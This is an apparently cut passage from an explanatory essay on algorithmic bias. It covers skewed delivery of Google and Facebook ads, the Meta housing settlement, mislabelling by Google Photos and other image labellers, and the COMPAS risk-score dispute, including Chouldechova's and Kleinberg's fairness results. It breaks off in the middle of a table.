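Sweeney compared different people's names, which may differ in more ways than race. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014; final version 2015) could isolate gender more cleanly because it simulated its users. Its program, AdFisher, opened 1,000 fresh browsers and used Google's page for editing advertising profiles to set the gender to female on half of them and male on the other half. Every browser then visited the same 100 employment websites and collected Google's ads from the Times of India's site.

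In May 2014, Google showed two ads for a service that coached people for "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. AdFisher assigned the genders at random, so the gender setting almost certainly caused the difference. The result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having run five experiments on gender.

The other four experiments were inconclusive. When the researchers repeated the test in July, the two coaching ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to simulated men, but that was too few to establish a difference. The study therefore shows that one advertiser's ads went mostly to men for a time, but not that Google generally hid good jobs from women.

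Datta and colleagues also could not tell who was responsible. The coaching service might have asked Google to show its ads to men, or Google's software might have predicted that men would click. Other advertisers might also have outbid the coaching service to reach women. Only an experimenter who was also the advertiser could separate these causes.

### How Facebook chose an audience

Ali, Korolova and colleagues bought their own Facebook ads for *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) to study delivery, the stage at which Facebook decides which eligible people see an ad. Earlier criticism had concentrated on targeting, when the advertiser chooses who is eligible. In 2016, ProPublica reporters had bought housing ads that excluded people with particular "ethnic affinities", and Facebook later agreed to remove age, gender and some other targeting options for housing, job and credit ads.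 The Department of Housing and Urban Development had accused Facebook of discrimination shortly before the 2019 study, and Facebook had replied that the department had "no evidence" about the role of its delivery system.

The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. To isolate the role of ad delivery, they ran ads at the same time, with the same budget and eligible audience, and changed only the content. Facebook reported the gender of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list race. They built audiences with Black voters from some areas and white voters from others, and inferred race from Facebook's report of where people saw the ad. They also repeated ads with the areas reversed so that local tastes would not distort the result.

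Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white in the most extreme cases. Supermarket cashier ads reached up to 85 per cent women, and taxi ads up to 75 per cent Black users. Every one of these people had been eligible for all the ads. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72 per cent Black and others only 51 per cent. (A generic comparison ad was also seen mainly by Black users, so the 51 per cent is the more unusual figure.)

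Budget alone affected the gender mix of an ad's audience. Men made up over 55 per cent of the audience for very cheap campaigns and under 45 per cent for expensive ones, which suggests that competition made women more expensive to reach. This might explain some of AdFisher's result, but it can't explain the difference between lumber and taxi ads, because those ran at the same time with equal budgets and faced the same competing advertisers.

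The researchers also looked for the source of the skew. When they swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either gender clicked. They then made stereotypically male and female pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all US users, the audience for the invisible male pictures was 58 per cent men, compared with 44 per cent for the invisible female ones. Since viewers couldn't see the pictures, Facebook's software was evidently classifying them and predicting who would be interested before anyone had responded to that ad.

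This is stronger evidence about the cause than Sweeney or AdFisher could offer. It shows that the platform's own prediction can skew an ad's audience even if the advertiser asks for everybody. "No evidence" was therefore no longer an adequate reply, although Ali and colleagues noted that they had measured only their own ads, which Facebook was optimising for clicks, and could not say how job or housing ads in general reached people.

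### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the United States sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under the Fair Housing Act. It was the government's first case against algorithmic bias under that law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The suit challenged Meta's ad targeting options, its tool for finding users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and its ad delivery system. The Justice Department alleged both disparate treatment, because Meta classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on them, and disparate impact, because the results differed between groups.

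Meta settled on the day the government filed the suit. It agreed to stop using the customer-matching tool for housing ads and not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe protected traits. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, according to the Justice Department's summary. The settlement also required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System, which makes the audience that sees a housing ad more closely resemble the audience eligible to see it.

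In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on numerical targets, which the department published. The targets covered the vast majority of housing ads on Meta's platforms and limited the variance between the audience eligible to see an ad and the audience that actually saw it. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep this variance to 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of those ads by sex and for 81.0 per cent by estimated race or ethnicity. For example, if women made up 50 per cent of an ad's eligible audience and 58 per cent of its actual audience, the ad would be within the limit. At 62 per cent the ad would exceed the limit, but Meta could still meet the target if enough other ads complied.

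Meta also had to give its figures to an independent reviewer, Guidehouse, and a court could settle disputes over access to information. HP, Nikon and Instant Checkmate had accepted no comparable oversight. Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024 and updated the last in December 2024.

Meeting the targets is not quite the same as giving people equal access to housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) identifies several weaknesses in the settlement's terms:

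- They count impressions, meaning the number of times an ad appears, and not the number of different people who see it. Showing the same 50 men an ad ten times counts as much as showing it once to 500.
- They allow levelling down. If 600 women and 400 men would have seen an ad, Meta can equalise the numbers by cutting the women to 400, which helps no man and costs 200 women the chance to see it.
- They let Meta apply the system selectively to small advertisers. This sits awkwardly with the Justice Department's statement that it would operate on all housing ads.

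The evaluators also tested Meta's system with real ads. It reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The evaluators' own alternative increased exposure for every group and cost advertisers less than Meta's system, so fairer delivery did not have to mean higher prices and smaller audiences.

The settlement covered only housing ads, although Ali and colleagues had found some of the largest skews in job ads. Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has a court-supervised obligation to meet the targets.

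## 2015: Google Photos labels two Black people as gorillas

Sweeney and the researchers who studied Facebook had to collect hundreds or thousands of results before they could show a difference between groups. One screenshot was enough to show the problem with Google Photos, because the label was insulting to the two people in the picture no matter how rarely the app made the same mistake with others.

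On the evening of 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, noticed that Google Photos, which Google had released a month earlier, had sorted his pictures by subject. The app had correctly grouped his pictures of aeroplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and his brother's graduation. But it had put selfies of Alciné and a friend at a concert, both of them Black, in an album called "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter and asked Google what kind of sample images could have led to this. In WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), he explained that comparing Black people to apes went back to the days of slavery, and that "of all derogatory terms to use, that one came up".

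About two hours after the tweet, Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief social architect, asked for permission to examine Alciné's account, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Tweets in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* show Alciné telling Zunger that searches for "gorilla" still brought up two of the photos after the first repair. The Telegraph's *Google Photos labels black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reported that Google removed the label from the app after a couple of failed attempts to adjust the algorithm. WNYC reported that the whole episode lasted 14 hours.

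Google acknowledged the error, and a spokesperson said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Zunger also promised longer-term work on which words the app should avoid when labelling photos of people, and on recognising dark-skinned faces.

### How a label gets onto a photograph

An image labeller gives a picture a score for each category it knows, often between 0 and 1. The scores depend on the patterns of colour, edge and texture that went with each label in the training data. In *What Google sees in an image*, a November 2026 study by the search-marketing firm RESONEO, Google's labels for a picture of hiking boots in snow included "footwear" at 0.99, "snow" at 0.98 and "sky" at 0.96. An app can display only the labels that score above some threshold.

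Google has not published the label scores for Alciné's photos, so this example uses invented ones to show how such an error could happen. Suppose an app displays every label that scores at least 0.7.

| Photograph | "Person" | "Gorilla" |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla in daylight | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| Gorilla behind scratched glass | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Two friends at a dim concert | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The friends' score for "person" falls just below the threshold, so the app labels them "gorilla". Raising the threshold for "gorilla" to 0.9 would prevent this, but the app would then also miss the gorilla behind the glass. Most people would accept that trade. The model can't make it on its own, because its scores don't reflect how much a mistake hurts. The Telegraph mentioned another user whose dogs Google Photos had labelled as horses. An ordinary training procedure treats that error as just as bad as the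 one Alciné reported, unless the engineers give one of them more weight.

An overall accuracy figure has the same defect, and it can also hide how a system treats one group, as with the face detectors. The hidden difference was large in CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with text. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) describes a test in which the model classified 10,000 pictures of faces, with "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan" added to the possible answers. CLIP chose one of these four for 4.9 per cent of the faces. But the rates for the seven racial groups in the data ranged from 0.0 to 14.4 per cent, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced the model. Black people had the highest rate, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of CLIP, also noted. These rates are probably much higher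 than a photo app's would be, since CLIP had to pick an answer from a short list and an app can leave a picture unlabelled.

Rarer errors are hard even to find. If a labelling system makes a particular mistake on one in every 1,000 photos of Black people, a test of 1,000 such photos has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1,000) of showing no such mistake. Testers would need about 3,000 photos without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, and about three million for a rate below one in a million.

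Even an error rate of one in a million may be too high for a product as large as Google Photos. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports that it has more than 1.5 billion monthly users and trillions of files. If 1 per cent of just one trillion files showed a Black person, that rate would put the gorilla label on 10,000 pictures.

### What caused the error

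Google does not seem to have published a diagnosis. Zunger said on Twitter that the software had failed to detect a face at all in some of the photos, and that Google had once had a problem with tagging people of all races as dogs. One guess is that a dim concert hall may have caused the kind of contrast problem that HP described in its webcams, so the labeller had to classify two dark shapes that no face detector had marked as human. This would fit Alciné's remark that the app made the mistake only with photos of him and this friend, which suggests that something about those pictures mattered as well as skin colour.

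Most commentators blamed the training data. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, for example, calls "biased and incomplete training data" the root cause. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* reports that Google itself said it had used too few photos of Black people. The replies from Zunger and the spokesperson that news outlets quoted in 2015 don't include that admission.

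The explanation is plausible, and Gender Shades drew attention in 2018 to how few dark-skinned faces some standard collections contained. But the CLIP tests show that the choice of labels can matter too. CLIP put 14 per cent of people aged 20 or under in a non-human category, the highest rate of any age group. That rate fell drastically when the researchers added "child" to the list of possible labels, without adding photographs or retraining the model. So even if Google had released a count of the Black faces in its training data, that count would not have been enough to establish the cause of the error.

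In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril lists other possible causes of such errors, such as prejudice among the people who tagged the training pictures, or engineers who did not optimise their models for fairness, but concludes that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit. Google has not published one for the 2015 error.

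### Testing the block

To test whether Google had repaired the model or only removed the label, the magazine Wired uploaded 40,000 animal pictures to Google Photos in January 2018. The app easily found pandas and poodles, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, according to New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018). It could still find baboons, gibbons and marmosets, as well as capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey".

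That last result shows fairly clearly that Google had blocked the word, since the software could tell a capuchin from other animals. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company still blocked several primate terms and said that image labelling was "nowhere near perfect". Wired also found that searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs of men and women of any race.

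The New York Times ran a smaller test in May 2023, with 44 images of people, animals and objects. PetaPixel reported that Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but none of the primates. Wired's searches for baboons had worked five years earlier, but the Times's failed, so Google may have widened the block. Google said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

Apple Photos also failed to find most primates. Its only results for "gorilla" were pictures containing the word, such as a photo of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment, so its reasons are less certain than Google's. An iPhone owner had described what looks like the same kind of block in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device*, a 2019 post on Apple's support forum. The owner's search for "monkey" found nothing, but a search for "animals" brought up the monkeys along with all the other animals.

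Nobody appears to have published another gorilla test of Google Photos since 2023, even though Google has rebuilt the search. The newer version, Ask Photos, uses Google's Gemini models to answer questions such as "What animals did I see on my trip last year?" Shah reported in June 2026 that some users found it bad at simple searches, such as for a monkey at the zoo. The old block might be the cause, but users also complain about searches unrelated to primates. Since March 2026, they have been able to switch back to the classic search.

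Google Photos still seems to block some search terms. According to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), a user found in August 2026 that neither Ask Photos nor the classic search returned pictures for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana", though a search for "hemp" found them. This isn't direct evidence about gorillas, but it suggests that a list of forbidden words is easier to get round when the model can interpret many other ways of asking for the same thing.

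The latest firm evidence of the primate block is the 2023 test and Google's statement about it. Museum of Failure says the block was still in place nearly a decade after the error, but describes no test. There is no public evidence that Google has lifted the block, or that the underlying model would now label Alciné's photos correctly.

### Arguments over the block

Blocking the label was probably the right decision in the first few hours. Google had tried to adjust the algorithm and failed, and every delay risked insulting someone else. Most users lose very little without the label because they have no photographs of gorillas, and those who do can find them by date.

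There is also an argument for blocking the label that holds even as the system improves. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, told WNYC that a machine might need thousands or millions of examples to learn to avoid all types of error. He said companies had to choose whether to use such systems knowing that "there will be mistakes". If even one error of this kind is intolerable and no amount of training can rule it out, a company that keeps its labeller has to stop the label from reaching users.

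Critics say Google treated an emergency measure as a repair. New York Magazine called it a "shoddy work-around" and suspected that a proper fix wasn't worth the money to Google. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, wrote that Google had "only patched over the problem". For a zookeeper or a primatologist, the missing search may also be one of the most useful the app could offer.

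The lack of evidence seems a more serious objection to the block than the loss of the search. In its 2023 statement, Google weighed that small, certain loss against a possible harm, but it has published no estimate of how likely the harm is. The block makes outside estimates almost impossible. Alciné discovered the error because the app displayed it. With the label hidden, users can't tell whether the model is making the same mistake on thousands of photos or on none.

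Google could answer this without lifting the block. It could test the hidden labels on photographs of people, sort the results by skin tone with the Monk scale, and publish how often "gorilla" would have appeared. The results would show whether the longer-term work Zunger promised had achieved anything, though even a very low rate would not prove that the block was unnecessary, for the reasons Bengio gave.

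Blocking labels also protects people only from the words on the list. Kayser-Bril described a Berlin lawyer whose iPhone had filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". When AlgorithmWatch, the research group that published the article, slightly altered one of the pictures, the label disappeared. Google Vision, Google's image-labelling service for other businesses, labelled the darker-skinned characters in the same picture "Mammals", but not those in the lighter version. Although people are mammals, Google otherwise seemed to use the label only for other animals. The evidence of racial bias in Apple's labels is less clear than it first appears, because a white colleague said that her children had also been labelled "Animal".

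In 2025 the photographer William Damien searched for "dog" on an iPhone and found a portrait of Damien's late grandmother Anna, a Black woman who lived past 100, among the results. PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025) includes the picture, a black-and-white print in which Damien had deliberately brought out her dark skin against a white shirt. The app had mislabelled only one of many photographs of her. Apple could hardly block the word "dog", which Damien often searched for to find pictures of a family pet. Damien asked instead for a way to mark the result as wrong and report it to Apple, which the iPhone did not offer. Google Photos had let users delete a wrong label as early as 2015, a useful feature that still leaves the correction to the person who has just seen the insult.

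### Flickr, a thermometer and a video prompt

Google had received a warning about this kind of error. In May 2015 Flickr, a photo-sharing site then owned by Yahoo, began tagging users' pictures automatically. Within two weeks people noticed that it had tagged Corey Deshon's portrait of a Black man named William with "ape" and "animal", according to CNN (2015). It had also tagged a picture of the gate at the Nazi concentration camp Dachau with "jungle gym".

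The Independent's *Flickr’s auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes* pointed out that Flickr gave a white woman the same tags as William. Two photographs can't show whether the error was more common for Black people. But even equal error rates would not make the harm equal, because "ape" has a history as a racial insult against Black people like William and not against white people.

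Flickr removed some of the tags from its vocabulary and said the software would improve as users deleted wrong ones, according to Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging*. The block was incomplete at first. When PetaPixel's *Flickr Fixing ‘Racist’ Auto-Tagging Feature After Black Man Mislabeled ‘Ape’* (2015) came out, William's portrait no longer had the tag "ape" but still had "animal".

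Kayser-Bril's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes how AlgorithmWatch tested Google Vision on pictures of hand-held thermometers in April 2020, when stations and airports were checking travellers for fever. The service labelled the device "gun" in a dark-skinned person's hand and "electronic device" in a similar picture of a light-skinned person. Because the two pictures differed in other ways, a second experiment used a single image of a dark-skinned hand. When a salmon-coloured overlay was added to the skin, the label changed from "gun" to "monocular".

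Google apologised and stopped returning "gun" for the picture within three days. Tracy Frey, a Google director, said the company had adjusted its confidence scores so that the service would apply the label more accurately. In the invented example above, the equivalent would be raising the threshold for "gorilla" to 0.9. Unlike blocking the label, this adjustment lets the service keep identifying real guns, which some customers presumably need.

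Frey also said that Google had found thermometers and other objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, and "no evidence of systemic bias". Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who tested several images, thought the result might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. The overlay experiment is good evidence that the colour of the hand changed the label in that picture, but it can't show how often this happens, because a small change to almost any part of an image may change a label whose score is close to the threshold. Kayser-Bril suggested that dark-skinned people had probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data, but he did not have the data to check.

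Mislabeling an object as a gun matters more than most labeling errors. Deborah Raji, a computer vision specialist then at the AI Now Institute in New York, said that American schools, concert halls and supermarkets used weapon-recognition tools, and that similar systems could easily have the same biases. In those places, a wrong label could bring security guards or the police to somebody holding a thermometer, which would be an allocative harm as well as an insult.

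Facebook made a similar error in 2021, when its software asked people who had watched a Daily Mail video of Black men whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates". Facebook called this an "unacceptable error", apologised, switched off the topic recommendations and said it was investigating the cause, according to WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). The Daily Mail had posted the video in June 2020, more than a year earlier.

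## 2016: COMPAS and the dispute over fair risk scores

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that scored criminal defendants in the United States, wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. Unlike Google, which had quickly apologised for its photo label, COMPAS's maker Northpointe insisted that its product was not biased. It cited figures showing that flagged defendants reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Both calculations used the same few thousand people, and researchers soon proved that a risk score can rarely satisfy both standards at once.

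### From treatment plans to prison sentences

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe, the company behind it, in 1989. According to ProPublica's main article, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the tool assessed both an offender's risk of committing another crime and needs such as drug treatment. The answers to its 137 questions come from criminal records or from the defendant, who might have to say how many friends take illegal drugs. No question asks about race, but Brennan acknowledged that it was hard to avoid items that correlate with it, such as poverty and joblessness, because leaving them out makes the score less accurate.

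The software turns some of the answers into a raw score, then ranks the defendant from 1 to 10 against a local population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Because the score is a rank, an 8 doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending.

Broward County, Florida, adopted the scores in 2008 to relieve its crowded jails. It scored nearly everyone soon after arrest and gave the results to the judges who decided whom to release before trial. Wisconsin attached the scores to the reports that judges read before sentencing. Judges there were supposed to use the scores mainly to choose people for probation or treatment.

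The scores could affect a sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. Judge James Babler looked at Zilly's scores, called them "about as bad as it could be", and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. Babler then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have chosen that length without the score. By the judge's account, COMPAS had added six months to Zilly's sentence. Such direct evidence is rare. In Broward County, ProPublica found only a slight correlation between high scores and longer detention before trial, which may have arisen because people with high scores had less money for bail.

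### Two years of arrests in Broward County

Larson, Mattu and colleagues tested the scores in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). They used a public-records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, about 4 per cent of the matches were wrong. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them again within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

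The test of error rates covered 7,214 people. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe's guide said that supervising agencies were more interested in those scores than in low ones.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| **False positive rate** | 805 ÷ 1,795 = 45% | 349 ÷ 1,488 = 23% |
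| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| **False negative rate** | 532 ÷ 1,901 = 28% | 461 ÷ 966 = 48% |

Both kinds of error worked against Black defendants. Those who did not reoffend were more likely than their white counterparts to be rated higher risk, and those who did reoffend were less likely to be rated low risk. The separate score for violent crime had a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38 per cent for Black defendants and 18 per cent for white defendants. It also predicted violence poorly, since only a fifth of the people it flagged were arrested for a violent crime within two years.

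Larson and colleagues at ProPublica also tried to isolate the effect of race by adjusting for age, gender, criminal record and later reoffending. They estimated that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. Critics later challenged this estimate more successfully than they did the table.

### What a flag means

In its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias. It said that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. Northpointe calculated the share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended, known as the positive predictive value (PPV). This was 63 per cent for Black defendants (1,369 out of 2,174) and 59 per cent for white defendants (505 out of 854).

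A score has predictive parity if its PPV above some cut-off is the same for every group. Calibration is similar but more detailed. It requires people with the same score to have the same chance of reoffending, whatever their group. Both matter to a judge. If a score of 7 meant a 70 per cent chance of reoffending for one race and 50 per cent for another, a judge who wanted accurate predictions would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race.

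ProPublica replied that the error rates mattered more to the people being scored. Among Black defendants, the tool had flagged 59 per cent, but only 51 per cent reoffended; among white defendants, it had flagged 35 per cent, but 39 per cent reoffended. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica's reporters that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and still be biased from the defendant's.

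But the reply also mixed up the two measures. It said that 45 per cent of "black, higher risk defendants" had been misclassified. The correct figure is 37 per cent (805 of 2,174), while 45 per cent is the share of Black defendants who did not reoffend but were rated higher risk. In a separate technical reply, ProPublica said that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, but its own table contradicts this. It had relied on a statistic that measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, but not how high those odds were to begin with.

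### A test from the psychology of exams

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed the data and harshly criticised ProPublica. They applied a standard from educational testing, under which a test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups.

| COMPAS category | White defendants who reoffended | Black defendants who reoffended |
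|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The percentages are fairly close, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference by race in how scores related to reoffending. The tool also ranked people about equally well in both groups. In a random pair of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, the reoffender had the higher score about 70 per cent of the time among Black defendants and 69 per cent among white defendants. This is good evidence for Northpointe's claim, though it doesn't address the error rates.

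Flores and colleagues had several objections to ProPublica's measurements. One was that Northpointe had developed the COMPAS scales for people on probation or parole, so testing them on people awaiting trial was not a fair test. But Broward County gave the scores to judges at pretrial hearings. ProPublica was testing the tool as the county used it, so this objection seems to be a stronger criticism of the county than of the journalists.

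Larson and colleagues had also tried counting only high scores as flags, although another objection to ProPublica's analysis was that it had not done this. When Flores and colleagues tried it, the false positive rates fell to 14 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white ones, but the ratio between the two rates grew from about two to almost three. The tool also missed many more reoffenders, 62 per cent of the Black ones and 80 per cent of the white ones.

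They made a stronger point when they said that a higher average score for one group is not by itself a sign of bias. They also pointed out that ProPublica had treated a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance as a real difference between the races, even though the sample had more than 10,000 people. They worried more that the article would discourage courts from using risk scores at all. Decades of studies had found statistical predictions more accurate than professional judgement. They hoped such tools would help to reduce the prison population, but did not endorse using them at sentencing.

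### Why the error rates had to differ

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two sets of findings were connected. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used an identity that links the false positive rate (FPR) to the base rate (p), the PPV and the false negative rate (FNR). It takes four steps to derive for a group of N people:

1. The number who reoffend is pN. The tool misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR).
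2. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, and wrong flags make up the remaining 1 − PPV. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags in total.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, which is (1 − p)N.
4. N cancels, leaving FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

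The Broward counts confirm it:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| PPV | 0.630 | 0.591 |
| FNR | 0.280 | 0.477 |
| p ÷ (1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| **FPR (product of the last three)** | **0.448** | **0.235** |

If Northpointe had made the tool's PPV and false negative rate exactly equal for the two groups, at 0.60 and 0.35, the false positive rates would still have been 46 per cent for Black defendants and 28 per cent for white ones. This is because the first factor depends only on the share of each group that reoffends, which no adjustment to the software can change. If the base rates differ, a tool with equal PPVs must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

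The PPVs and both error rates cannot all be equal here, so Chouldechova considered which to let differ. A court could keep the PPVs equal and bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the white rate, but the tool would then miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 per cent. It could equalise the PPVs and the false negative rates and accept the remaining gap in false positives, as in the example above. Or it could let the PPVs differ, for example by setting a different cut-off for each race. She thought this might be the best choice in some cases, and found that even a small difference in PPV allowed much more room to adjust the error rates. But separate cut-offs openly treat people differently because of race, which American courts seldom allow a government to do.

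She also calculated how the gap could affect sentences. If every medium or high score added 12 months to a sentence, then among defendants who were not going to reoffend, Black defendants would serve on average (0.448 − 0.235) × 12, or about 2.6 months, more than white defendants. Judges don't apply the scores this mechanically, but the example shows how a tool with predictive parity can have a disparate impact.

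Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.

A small example shows why the conditions conflict. In a calibrated system, a group's scores add up to the number of its members who reoffend. Suppose 50 people in a group of 100 reoffend, and those 50 have an average score of 0.6. Their scores add up to 30, so the other 50 people's scores must add up to 20, an average of 0.4. In a second group of 100, 40 people reoffend, also with an average score of 0.6. Their scores add up to 24, which leaves 16 for the other 60 people, an average of about 0.27. People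 who will not reoffend therefore get higher scores on average in the first group than in the second.

The theorem has two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the sums come out the same for both groups. If prediction is perfect, every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, so there are no errors to fall unevenly on the two groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if one of these exceptions nearly holds. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it would also apply if a panel of judges estimated the probabilities instead of software.

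### Were both sides right?

People now often say that both sides were right, and their arithmetic mostly was. COMPAS had very different error rates for Black and white defendants, and the defendants it flagged as high risk reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups.

But the two sides also drew conclusions that the arithmetic could not settle. Northpointe called the error rates "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", according to ProPublica. This makes some sense, because a judge can't tell in advance which defendants will turn out to be false positives. But a county deciding whether to buy the tool can use the error rates, and so can a legislature deciding what a high score should lead to. Northpointe also described the gap as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules". Some gap does follow mathematically from equal PPVs and unequal base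 rates, but a court doesn't have to accept the consequences. It could attach a milder penalty to the score or stop using it.

The difference in base rates explains only part of the gap in false positive rates. If the two groups had had equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, but it was actually 1.9 times as high.

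ProPublica called the software "biased against blacks" in its subtitle, which suggests more than a difference in error rates. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found that a model using only a defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Young people reoffend more often, and the Black defendants were presumably younger on average. The gap in error rates alone therefore can't show that a program judges people by race, though some people would still call an age rule unfair if it kept more Black people in jail.

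Which measure deserves more weight depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a high score leads to jail, a false positive means locking up somebody who would have done no harm, and a gap in that error rate is hard to defend. If it leads to an offer of drug treatment, being flagged may be a benefit, and the people the tool misses have the most to complain about. Broward County and Wisconsin used the scores to inform custody decisions, so ProPublica's measure seems more important there.

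### Arrests are not crimes

All these calculations treat a new arrest as proof of reoffending and the absence of one as proof of good behaviour. Chouldechova warned that this could be misleading, because police never identify many offenders. According to FBI figures she cited, police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 500 in each commit another crime. Police arrest 80 per cent of the offenders in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, perhaps because they patrol the first group's neighbourhood more heavily. The records show base rates of 40 and 30 per cent, though both groups reoffended at the same rate. A score calibrated to these records will rate the first group as riskier, and a test like the one Flores and colleagues used will not reveal the problem, because it checks the score against the same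 arrests.

The false positive rates are unreliable too. In this example, 100 of the 600 people in the first group who were not rearrested had nonetheless committed a new crime, as had 200 of the 700 in the second. Nobody knows the equivalent figures for Broward County, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing.

Flores and colleagues wrote that such differences "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system". Yet they later interpreted the higher scores of Black defendants as mostly reflecting "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism", without accounting for the system's behaviour. If heavier policing causes part of the difference, even a perfectly calibrated score passes that part on to the judge.

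This is a problem with the target, so collecting more arrest records would not help. A health programme later had a similar problem when it used patients' costs to measure how ill they were. Using convictions instead of arrests would exclude people arrested for something they did not do, but it would still count only people the police had caught.

### 998 people too many

The economist Matias Barenstein found a mistake in ProPublica's data that researchers had missed for three years while using it to test ideas about fairness. He found it by plotting the dates on which the county had scored people. ProPublica's records ended in early April 2016, so only people scored by April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. ProPublica applied this cutoff to people with no new arrest but not to those who had one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, counted 998 reoffenders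 who should not have been in the sample. Without them, the overall rate of reoffending falls from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
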